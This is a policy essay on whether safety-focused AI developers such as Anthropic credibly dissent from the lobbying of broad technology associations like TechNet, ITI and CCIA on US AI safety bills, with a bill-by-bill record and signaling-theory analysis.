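# Whether safety-focused AI developers can dissent credibly inside broad technology associations

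## What technology associations do for AI developers

Companies pay dues to a technology association, which lobbies, and often sues, on behalf of their industry. Several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, belong to broad US associations. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google belong to at least one each, and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) has belonged to at least two. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet the associations have spent much of the time since then trying to stop or override state AI laws, including some that address catastrophic risks. A company that means its warnings may therefore be helping to pay for lobbying against laws it wants. If it voices disagreement,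 legislators, journalists and its own staff have to judge how seriously to take it.

Most US trade associations are nonprofit corporations with a tax exemption under section 501(c)(6) of the Internal Revenue Code, which covers "business leagues". The exemption doesn't cap lobbying, provided that the association serves a line of business as a whole rather than one firm. Federal lobbying law requires associations to report their lobbying spending every quarter. Neither law governs how an association chooses its positions, which depends on its bylaws, board and staff.

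Dues usually rise with a company's size, and big members usually hold the board seats. TechNet, one of the broad associations, named the venture capitalist Mamoon Hamid chair of its Executive Council for a two-year term, apparently in 2026. The ten council members it listed at the time included senior lawyers from Google, Amazon, Intuit and Nasdaq, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. A frontier developer can thus belong to an association, and lend it some prestige, without a place in its leadership.

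### The main groups and their members

Seven associations come up repeatedly in fights over AI law. Four of them describe themselves in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), a federal appeals court filing that backed Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon.

- TechNet is a network of technology chief executives and senior executives that lobbies in Washington and in the states. OpenAI and Anthropic had both joined by October 2024.
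- The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents companies from chipmakers to AI laboratories. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia were members in September 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which also reported that Anthropic was leaving.
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) dates from 1972 and, by CCIA's own account, lobbies in the US, the EU and the UK and runs a litigation center. Google and Meta were members in December 2025, as Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback* noted.
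- The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) represents the consumer electronics business and runs the annual CES trade show.
- The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) speaks for companies "in the business of information", a category in which it includes developers of AI models.
- Chamber of Progress is a center-left industry coalition. Its members included Google, Amazon and Apple in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).
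- NetChoice campaigns for free enterprise online and sues states often. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago's Social Media Tax*, a 2026 report, named Meta, Google and Amazon as members.

OpenAI and, later, Anthropic had joined TechNet by October 1, 2024. TechNet's announcements welcoming them are undated, but its *Member Announcements* page shows that the next intake after Anthropic's included the AI company Cohere and the chipmaker TSMC, and Axios reported that intake on October 1. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic still belonged to TechNet in December 2026 is unconfirmed, so anyone who wants to hold either company to a TechNet position should check its membership first.

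The record is better for ITI. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) named OpenAI as a member in March 2026. In June, an ITI executive told a Senate committee what "ITI member companies" had done about cybersecurity, citing one Anthropic program and one OpenAI program. Anthropic's membership ended in September over export controls on chips.

Google belongs to at least five of the seven groups, so when several associations sign the same letter, the number of signatures overstates the number of separate interests behind it.

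### How a position goes out in every member's name

In a typical association, the staff draft a position, members' lobbyists comment on it in a committee, and the board or the chief executive settles whatever is unresolved. Associations tend to call the result a consensus, but at ITI this evidently doesn't require every member to agree. In September 2026, ITI sent a letter asking Congress to strip three export-control bills from the annual defense bill, and its spokesperson told Axios that this was the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership". Anthropic, which was still a member when the letter went out, supported all three bills.

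Chamber of Progress, by contrast, gives its corporate partners no vote or veto over its positions and says it does not speak for any individual partner, according to the self-description in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* profile. A partner can therefore say that a position it dislikes is not its own, but it has less formal power to change that position than it would with a vote.

An association can use an agreed position in several ways, the simplest of which is a letter. On March 4, 2026, as the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ITI sent a letter expressing concern about such a designation without naming the company, Reuters reported. The same day, CCIA (2026) announced a separate joint letter to the White House with SIIA, TechNet and BSA, a software association. General wording like ITI's is easier for a large membership to accept, but it also makes it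 hard for outsiders to tell which members cared about the issue.

Associations are more explicit in testimony about whom they speak for. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told the Senate Banking Committee on June 11 that ITI represents 80 companies, including "leading frontier AI labs." Flynn then criticized the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track exported AI chips. Anthropic later left ITI over this bill and two others. The passage mentions no disagreement among the 80 companies, so senators could not tell from it that a frontier developer might disagree.

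An association can sue as the named plaintiff on behalf of its members, who can gain legal protection while staying almost entirely out of view. *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision, allows this if at least one member could have sued, the case fits the association's purpose, and the claim doesn't require individual members to take part. NetChoice (2024) sued on this basis over a California law on minors' use of social media, and asked the judge to block enforcement "against NetChoice members". Associations also support one another's cases. CTA, ITI and TechNet joined a Supreme Court brief led by Chamber of Progress (2023) that backed NetChoice's challenge to content-moderation laws in Florida and Texas.

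Technology associations also do much of their work informally. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how ITI's affiliate flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. Several of the aides worked for members or committees involved in AI legislation. Four days after the aides returned, two House members published a draft federal AI bill. The trip shows the sort of access an association can arrange, but the timing doesn't show that it shaped the bill, since a 269-page draft takes far longer than four days to write.

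### What the associations want, and why

The associations' largest shared aim in AI policy is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can be a ceiling, which forbids states to go further than the federal rule, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. The June 2026 draft bill leaned toward a ceiling. It would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Its sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In November one of them, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline that turned the act's preemption clause into a floor.

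*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) presents CCIA's argument for a single national rulebook. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. A company that sells the same product in fifty states may have to meet definitions, deadlines and paperwork requirements that don't match, and the cost is harder on a small company than a large one. CCIA made the same complaint about fragmentation in May 2026, when it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it. A federal floor wouldn't solve this problem because states could still add their own requirements, which is why the choice between a floor and a ceiling matters so much to the industry.

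The number of state laws is decent evidence that the patchwork exists, but weaker evidence about frontier safety rules. As Shaw pointed out, the state laws of 2025 also covered algorithmic discrimination, privacy, deepfakes and automated hiring. Many of those laws matter to a firm that screens job applicants. Laws about catastrophic risk from the largest models are a small share of the total.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, also estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. The figure is therefore mostly a forecast of growth, with few savings in the ordinary sense, and it depends on an assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast noted that the assumptions are CCIA's own.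 I would not rely on the number, though the direction of the effect is plausible.

Associations also argue that new AI mandates would duplicate existing law. NetChoice (2026), for example, told Connecticut legislators that the state's statutes on unfair trade practices and data privacy already address AI-related risks. This argument is reasonable for deceptive chatbots or misused personal data, but it is much weaker for risks such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, which consumer law was never written to prevent.

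On China, Flynn testified that sales abroad pay for research at home, and that about three-quarters of US semiconductor sales in 2023 were outside the country. Flynn argued that if Washington restricts exports on its own, foreign suppliers will take the lost business and the controls will achieve little. Flynn also argued that customers want certainty before they sign contracts, and that a government tracking mandate would feed existing European fears that Washington can switch American technology off. ITI would prefer controls that allies adopt together. Supporters of the chip bills are also concerned about the rivalry with China, but they reach the opposite conclusion because they want to keep the best chips away from China's military and AI laboratories.

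The associations do support some safety work. Flynn asked Congress to give a statutory basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that assesses frontier models. ITI also praised the June draft bill, which would have required large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year. ITI seems willing to accept some mandatory duties if preemption comes with them.

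The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* names 25 backers of Senator Ted Cruz's framework and of the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. The list includes ITI, NetChoice, SIIA and TechNet, as well as the US Chamber of Commerce, Meta and Microsoft. It does not include CCIA, CTA, Chamber of Progress, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

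Absence from the list doesn't establish opposition to the bill. CCIA is absent too, and it campaigns hard for lighter and more uniform rules. Google isn't listed under its own name, but it belongs to three of the associations that signed. A company's dues can support a bill that the company hasn't signed on to itself, and an outsider who looks only at the list can't tell whether a company objected or was happy to let the association speak for it.

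### Where this leaves the developers

Developers differ in how closely they agree with their associations. OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing Washington to block state AI rules in August 2025, Bloomberg Government reported, so the associations' position on preemption largely matched theirs. Anthropic's position was further from that of its associations. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks". That same month ITI, with Anthropic still a member, was promising to help Congress "advance preemptive federal AI legislation". Both positions allow for a federal law that displaces state ones, but they differ on how strong that law has to be.

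OpenAI has tried to clarify who speaks for it with a general disclaimer. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, states that "no outside political group" represents the company's views and endorses rigorous testing and strong safety standards. A super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally supports prompted the statement. The statement doesn't mention trade associations, and ten days later ITI was still speaking for its members, including OpenAI.

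A frontier developer that disagrees with its association has four main options, and it can combine some of them:

- It can stay in and use its voice, which means trying to change the association's positions by arguing, voting or threatening to leave.
- It can choose exit and end its membership, or it can decline to join in the first place.
- It can form a narrow coalition, a body limited to a few frontier developers or to companies and groups that agree on one policy.
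- It can publish its disagreements, most fully in an alignment review, which compares the company's policy positions with those of its associations and reports what it did about each conflict.

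## Where Anthropic and the associations have parted on AI laws

Since 2024, Anthropic has taken a different position from one or more technology associations on most of the major US proposals about catastrophic AI risk. The usual account, that Anthropic backed a bill and associations it belonged to fought it, is roughly right for one California law. For most of the other proposals, either Anthropic's position was weaker than this account implies, or there is no sign that it belonged to the associations on the other side.

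### How to record a disagreement

Five facts establish a disagreement, and an observer needs to collect them separately for each bill:

- **The company's exact position.** A company can support a bill, support it if legislators amend it, oppose it unless they amend it, oppose it outright, or say nothing.
- **The association's exact position**, in the same terms.
- **The dates.** Bills change quickly, so a letter from early July may concern a different text from the one that legislators passed in late July.
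- **Whether the company named the association.** If it didn't, legislators have to discover the conflict for themselves.
- **Whether the company was a member at the time.** If it wasn't, two lobbies disagreed, which happens every day. Dissent requires a member to depart from a position that its own association took.

Letters and official lists of positions are the best evidence of these disagreements. News reports tend to sort everyone into supporters and opponents, and they rarely mention association membership.

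### SB 1047: an attempt at amendment

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required frontier developers to adopt comprehensive safety protocols before training a model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down.

In July 2024, Anthropic said it would support California's SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes and do less to enforce detailed rules beforehand. After legislators made many changes in August, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain. TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed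 the bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

A year later, Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. Amodei saw a good idea in the bill but worried that precise mandatory tests would go out of date in a fast-moving field. This fits the 2024 letters. Anthropic neither fought SB 1047 to the end nor fully endorsed it, so citing the bill as proof of the company's courage or hypocrisy overstates the record.

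It is also unclear whether Anthropic was dissenting from an association it belonged to. The earliest evidence of its TechNet membership dates from two days after the veto, so it may have been a member while TechNet lobbied against the bill or may have joined just after the veto.

### SB 53, and what "oppose unless amended" means

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill based mainly on disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. Developers must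 report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Newsom signed it three weeks later.

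Accounts of the fight often put the tech lobby on the other side as a single bloc. The official record, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), is more precise. For a hearing on September 11, the committee's staff listed the registered positions:

- Anthropic supported the bill, along with several dozen civil society, labor and AI safety groups. It was the only frontier developer on any of the lists. OpenAI, Google and Meta registered no position of their own.
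- Chamber of Progress, CTA and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, among others, opposed it.
- TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it *unless amended*.

ITI, NetChoice and SIIA do not appear at all.

The difference matters because an association that opposes a bill unless amended has told legislators which changes would end its opposition. In a joint letter, TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber asked for 60 days to fix violations before any penalty, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and stronger protection of trade secrets. They also wanted clear language that a developer isn't responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified, and they objected to special whistleblower rules for a single industry.

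One request from the three associations would have broadened the bill. They complained that the revenue threshold let small developers of dangerous models escape the main duties, and they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic's support letter, by contrast, praised the exemption for smaller companies. However, demanding that a bill regulate startups may also be a way to make it harder to pass.

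TechNet and Anthropic disagreed about the terms of SB 53, a transparency bill, while Chamber of Progress and CTA registered opposition to the whole bill. Anthropic could easily correct a claim that TechNet simply opposed SB 53, and that correction would distract from the real conflict. Anthropic's first position on SB 1047 was also conditional and should be described just as precisely.

The condition shouldn't be given much weight, however, because California's legislature had only days left in its session, almost no time to make the changes the groups wanted. A legislator who counted TechNet as a no that week would have been right in practice. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the September 5 amendments. That warning can't apply to the joint letter, which discusses those amendments, but it could apply to Chamber of Progress or CTA.

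The same amendments affect how much Anthropic's endorsement can show about its independence from the associations. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later, writing in its letter that SB 53 would formalize practices that Anthropic and other developers already followed. Amodei told KQED that the bill could go further.

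Anthropic was probably still a TechNet member when it supported SB 53, which would make its support a case of dissent from within the association. It had joined at least eleven months earlier, and there is no known report that it had left. Its support letter, as the committee reproduced it, doesn't mention TechNet or any other association.

### The RAISE Act: support that came late

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its penalties were far higher than California's, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

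Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported that Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, CCIA, the Business Software Alliance and others wrote to legislative leaders on May 12, 2025, to oppose the bill. Their main complaint was that it would regulate developers before they released a model.

Anthropic had no official position when the bill passed. Its co-founder Jack Clark posted that the bill was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that the criticism was wrong because the bill didn't apply to small companies.

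Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic welcomed the result. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* later said that the company "has supported these laws", referring to "several recent state laws" on transparency. In New York, Anthropic supported the law as signed, but not the tougher bill that legislators were voting on in June 2025, when its support might have counted for more. There is also no sign that Anthropic belonged to the groups Bloomberg Law named, so even its later support was not dissent from within them.

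### Attempts to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, except laws that made it easier to adopt AI, as GBH's *Trump is trying to ban states from regulating AI* (2025) reported. Fourteen Massachusetts legislators asked their congressional delegation to fight it. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. A later attempt to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court.

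Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year freeze in June 2025 and proposed a federal transparency standard. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he suggested that states could pass narrow disclosure rules that would give way to a federal framework, and that Congress could then preempt them for uniformity. Like the associations, he wanted a uniform national rule, but he objected to wiping out state laws while there was nothing to replace them.

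An association can campaign for one national rulebook without supporting the 2025 freeze, so its general support for preemption doesn't show that it backed that provision.

By June 2026 Anthropic had set a much stricter condition. On June 10 it asked Congress not to block state AI laws (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). The detailed policy framework accompanying that request proposed that Congress leave state law alone unless it enacts a regime for catastrophic risk that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework" (Anthropic, 2026). Those measures include independent evaluation of the most capable models, risk reports every six months, and some way to block or deter dangerous deployments.

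Even if Congress did all this, Anthropic wanted any preemption to be narrow:

- It should reach only the specific functions that Congress chose to take over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators.
- Courts should resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states.
- A developer that complied with federal law should get no immunity from lawsuits under state law.

In 2025, Amodei was willing to give up state AI laws in exchange for a federal disclosure standard. A year later, Anthropic no longer was, and it explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

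This is also the clearest conflict with an association to which Anthropic certainly belonged. The three-year bar on state laws in the June draft bill, which ITI praised, appears wider than anything Anthropic's framework would allow. But readers can see the conflict only by comparing the two positions, because Anthropic's preemption proposal mentions neither ITI nor the draft.

OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on June 2. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's approach as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI and Anthropic both drew on the state laws for a national standard, but Anthropic had stated an explicit condition for letting Congress displace them.

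### Massachusetts and evaluations every four months

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate went further than any state had. Senators were working on a $575 million economic development bill that already contained some transparency rules for frontier developers. On July 23, Senator Rush offered an amendment, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), with three recurring duties for large ones:

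- They would publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models at least every 180 days.
- They would hire an independent evaluator at least every 120 days to assess those risks, including the risks that arise if the models can automate AI research.
- They would hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following the transparency rules.

Evaluators would see unredacted documents and the company's most capable models, and publish their findings. A developer could pay them at market rates but couldn't make payment depend on the result. The state couldn't use the findings to stop AI development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The Senate passed the package just after midnight on July 24, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported in *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

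Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Google and OpenAI opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarized The Information's September report, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that states should adopt a uniform standard based on a recent Illinois law. That law requires one outside audit a year, which mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines. Fowler compared this to a car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. The evaluations would be a burden, since evaluators would need a lot of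 access and staff time. But the amendment doesn't make any release wait for an evaluation, so any delay would come from the work involved.

#### What the associations actually opposed

On July 1, CCIA and SIIA (2026) opposed an earlier version of the bill that required one compliance audit a year. On July 7, CCIA and SIIA (2026) made nearly identical objections to a House amendment with the same requirement. Both letters came more than two weeks before Rush's amendment, so neither can count as a position on evaluations every 120 days. Since the associations objected to one audit a year, they would presumably dislike three or more evaluations on top of it.

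On July 31 the Massachusetts High Technology Council, a state business group, asked the legislators negotiating the final bill to omit or substantially revise the Senate text's "frequent independent testing and audits". It made the request in a memo, *Competitiveness Priorities for An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (Mahoney, 2026). The council wanted rules that matched federal and multistate standards and gave companies time to correct good-faith mistakes. It supported the bill's $75 million for AI and emerging technologies.

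Anthropic isn't known to belong to CCIA, SIIA or the council. It was still a member of ITI that summer, but ITI isn't known to have taken a position on the Massachusetts proposal. The episode therefore shows Anthropic breaking with other developers and much of the industry's lobby, but it doesn't show a member breaking with its own association.

#### The argument over whether evaluators exist

CCIA and SIIA mainly argued that nobody is ready to do these audits, because there are no widely recognized certifications or licenses for AI auditors and no settled standards for them to apply. They wanted Massachusetts to study the question first, as Virginia had decided to do.

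Anthropic accepts most of the premise, acknowledging in its June framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". But it draws the opposite conclusion, that governments should require evaluations within six months of passing a law, and should set standards and fund new evaluators along the way. Anthropic and the associations disagree about whether a legal duty has to wait for a profession of evaluators or can help create one.

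The associations have a fair point about the timetable in the Senate's text. The attorney general would have a year to produce a plan for evaluator standards, and developers' first evaluations might be due before then, so the early ones could be inconsistent. But a study produces no evaluations, and it does little to attract people into a business without guaranteed customers. The letters' concern for small businesses and startups is weaker, because the audit duty applied only to large frontier developers.

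Federal officials have since weakened the case for waiting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December 2026 the White House's task force on superintelligence had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Developers will have to find auditors whether or not Massachusetts acts.

#### A close match with Anthropic's own proposals

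The Senate's text closely resembles Anthropic's framework, published the month before. In both, evaluators consider whether the company's risk report gives adequate information, how rigorous its analysis is, whether its redactions are appropriate, and whether they disagree with its claims. Both also call for exploring a licensing system and supporting "nascent organizations" that want to become evaluators.

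The overlap shows that Anthropic supported a bill very close to what it had asked for. It doesn't establish who wrote the text, because legislators often borrow from published proposals. The Massachusetts bill set a minimum frequency for evaluations, while Anthropic had asked only for "regular" ones. Anthropic also wanted some authority able to block or deter dangerous models, which the bill didn't include.

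#### Where the bill stood

*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House had passed its version, which had no frontier AI rules, by 148 votes to 2 on July 8. A committee of six legislators has been negotiating since July 30, and the bill was still in committee on December 3. It will expire if it doesn't reach Governor Maura Healey by the end of the session on January 5, 2027. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported that in November the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubted that legislators would finish every outstanding bill in time. Even if they finish this one, the negotiators could drop the AI provisions.

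### The record in one table

| Measure | Anthropic | Associations | Did Anthropic name an association? | Was it a member then? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Support if amended (July); benefits "likely" exceed costs (August) | TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed | No known case | TechNet: unclear | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Support (September 8) | Chamber of Progress and CTA opposed; TechNet and CCIA opposed unless amended | Not in its support letter | TechNet: probably | Law, September 2025 |
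| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | No position at passage (June); welcomed the signed law (December) | CCIA, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed (May 12) | No known case | Not known to belong to these groups | Law, December 2025, after changes |
| Ten-year freeze on state laws (Congress, 2025) | Opposed (June) | Many favored preemption in general | No known case | TechNet: probably | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 |
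| Federal preemption (June 2026) | Only with a rigorous federal law, and then narrowly | ITI praised a draft with a three-year bar on state laws | Not in its preemption proposal | ITI: yes | No preemption law by December 2026 |
| Independent evaluations (Massachusetts, 2026) | Support | CCIA and SIIA opposed annual audits (July 1 and 7); no known position on the 120-day rule | No known case | Not known to belong to either | In negotiation; expires January 5, 2027 |

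The strongest candidates for dissent by Anthropic as a member are its positions on SB 53, which differed from TechNet's, and on preemption in June 2026, which differed from ITI's. In both cases Anthropic announced its own view without mentioning the association. A legislator could have read Anthropic's letter on SB 53 and TechNet's joint letter in the same committee file without learning that Anthropic was paying dues to TechNet. Anthropic broke with ITI much more visibly in September 2026, when it left over chip exports.

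Anthropic did not directly sign a July 2026 letter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It is unconfirmed whether an association signed on behalf of its members, so the letter can't yet count as a disagreement between Anthropic and an association. If ITI did sign, Anthropic's dues were supporting the letter at the time, whether or not the company agreed with it.

### Federal bills in December 2026

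A dispute over preemption was still holding up federal AI legislation in summer 2026. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that this one dispute could derail a needed law.

By early December the leading proposals had become more favorable to state laws. Hashim and colleagues identified three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system, and would give the government power to block dangerous models.

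- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The November outline also added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
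- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, and would make developers liable for some unintended actions that their models take. Most of its measures would begin only after 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

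State proposals are getting stricter as well. In November, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended giving California the power to cap self-improving AI and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with legislators, starting in January, on the recommendations. If the legislature follows the report, companies and associations will have to take positions on a bill much stricter than SB 53.

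## What makes a developer's dissent credible

When Anthropic sent legislators a letter supporting SB 53, it might have wanted the law, or it might have wanted to look responsible while hoping the bill would die. A legislator couldn't tell which from the wording, because a company with either motive would have written much the same letter. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and governments, and their models provide a fairly practical way to judge a developer's dissent.

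In what follows, a company is sincere if it wants the outcome it claims to want on a particular bill, and insincere if it claims to support the bill but would rather see it fail. This simplifies real companies, because a safety team may want a law that the company's lobbyists dislike, and a company can be sincere about one bill and not about the next.

### Why free statements carry little information

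Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that when the two sides want different things, the sender in equilibrium reveals only a range that contains the truth, never the exact value. In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior.

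Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its models are on a scale from 0 to 1, while a legislator thinks every value is equally likely. The legislator wants a rule whose strictness equals the danger, and the developer wants one that is 0.1 less strict. If the legislator believed whatever number the developer reported, the developer would report 0.1 less than the true value. The legislator would come to correct for this, the developer would understate the danger further, and soon the legislator could learn nothing from the numbers.

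A cruder message can still be credible. The developer reports "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The legislator answers "low" with a strictness of 0.35 and "high" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a danger of 0.7, the developer would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both answers, so it has no reason to lie when the danger is above or below that cutoff. The cutoff rises as the gap between what the two sides want grows. At a gap of 0.25 it reaches 1, and the developer's messages carry no information.

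MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk describe two extremes. Statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker can reveal everything if the two sides want the same thing, but they convey no information if the sides' interests are directly opposed. So a legislator can reasonably trust a developer's advice that a bill's definition covers the wrong models by accident, even if giving it requires no sacrifice, at least when both want the definition fixed. General support for AI regulation deserves much less trust, since a company that plans to fight every actual bill can announce it too.

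Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places communication on a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Much of what companies tell the public about their lobbying falls between the two. The public might never discover that a company's claim about its vote in an association's committee was false, but a dozen other members would know.

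### When a cost separates sincere companies from the rest

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how observers can learn from what people do when they can't rely on what people say. In Spence's model, employers can see an applicant's education but not their ability. If education takes less effort for able people, they may get so much of it that others don't find it worthwhile to match them. Employers can then infer ability from a degree, even if the schooling taught nothing useful.

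The same reasoning gives a condition for companies. Let R be the reputational gain a company gets when observers believe it is sincere, which might include easier recruiting and a better hearing from regulators. An act separates the two kinds of company when:

**cost to a sincere company < R < cost to an insincere company**

Suppose a company gains R = 10 by endorsing a bill, but a sincere company loses 6 by doing so and an insincere one loses 14. Endorsing leaves the sincere company with a net gain of 4 and the insincere one with a net loss of 4, so only the sincere company endorses. An observer can therefore infer from an endorsement that the company is sincere.

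An endorsement hurts an insincere company more than a sincere one because it can affect whether the bill passes. Suppose any company that endorses the bill loses 10 units of value in lobbying time and damaged relations with the rest of the industry, and the endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. For a sincere company that would gain 40 from the law, the higher chance is an expected gain of 4, while for an insincere company that would lose 40, it is an expected loss of 4.

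| | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying time and damaged relations | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of better odds for the bill | −4 | +4 |
| Total cost of endorsing | 6 | 14 |
| Reputational gain (R) | 10 | 10 |
| Net result | +4 | −4 |

The units are arbitrary. If a bill is certain to pass or certain to fail, an endorsement doesn't change the odds. Both companies then lose the same 10 units by endorsing it, so observers can't use the endorsement to tell them apart.

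A larger reputational reward can also make a signal less informative. If public concern about AI raises R to 15, the insincere company gains by endorsing too, so observers can't tell the two companies apart. If R falls to 5, neither company endorses, and the sincere company's silence looks like indifference. Dissent is therefore credible only if an insincere company would lose more by dissenting than it would gain in reputation.

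### Sinking costs and tying hands

A company may give something up when it sends a signal, or only later if it backs down. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders try to convince other states that they care about a dispute. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking.

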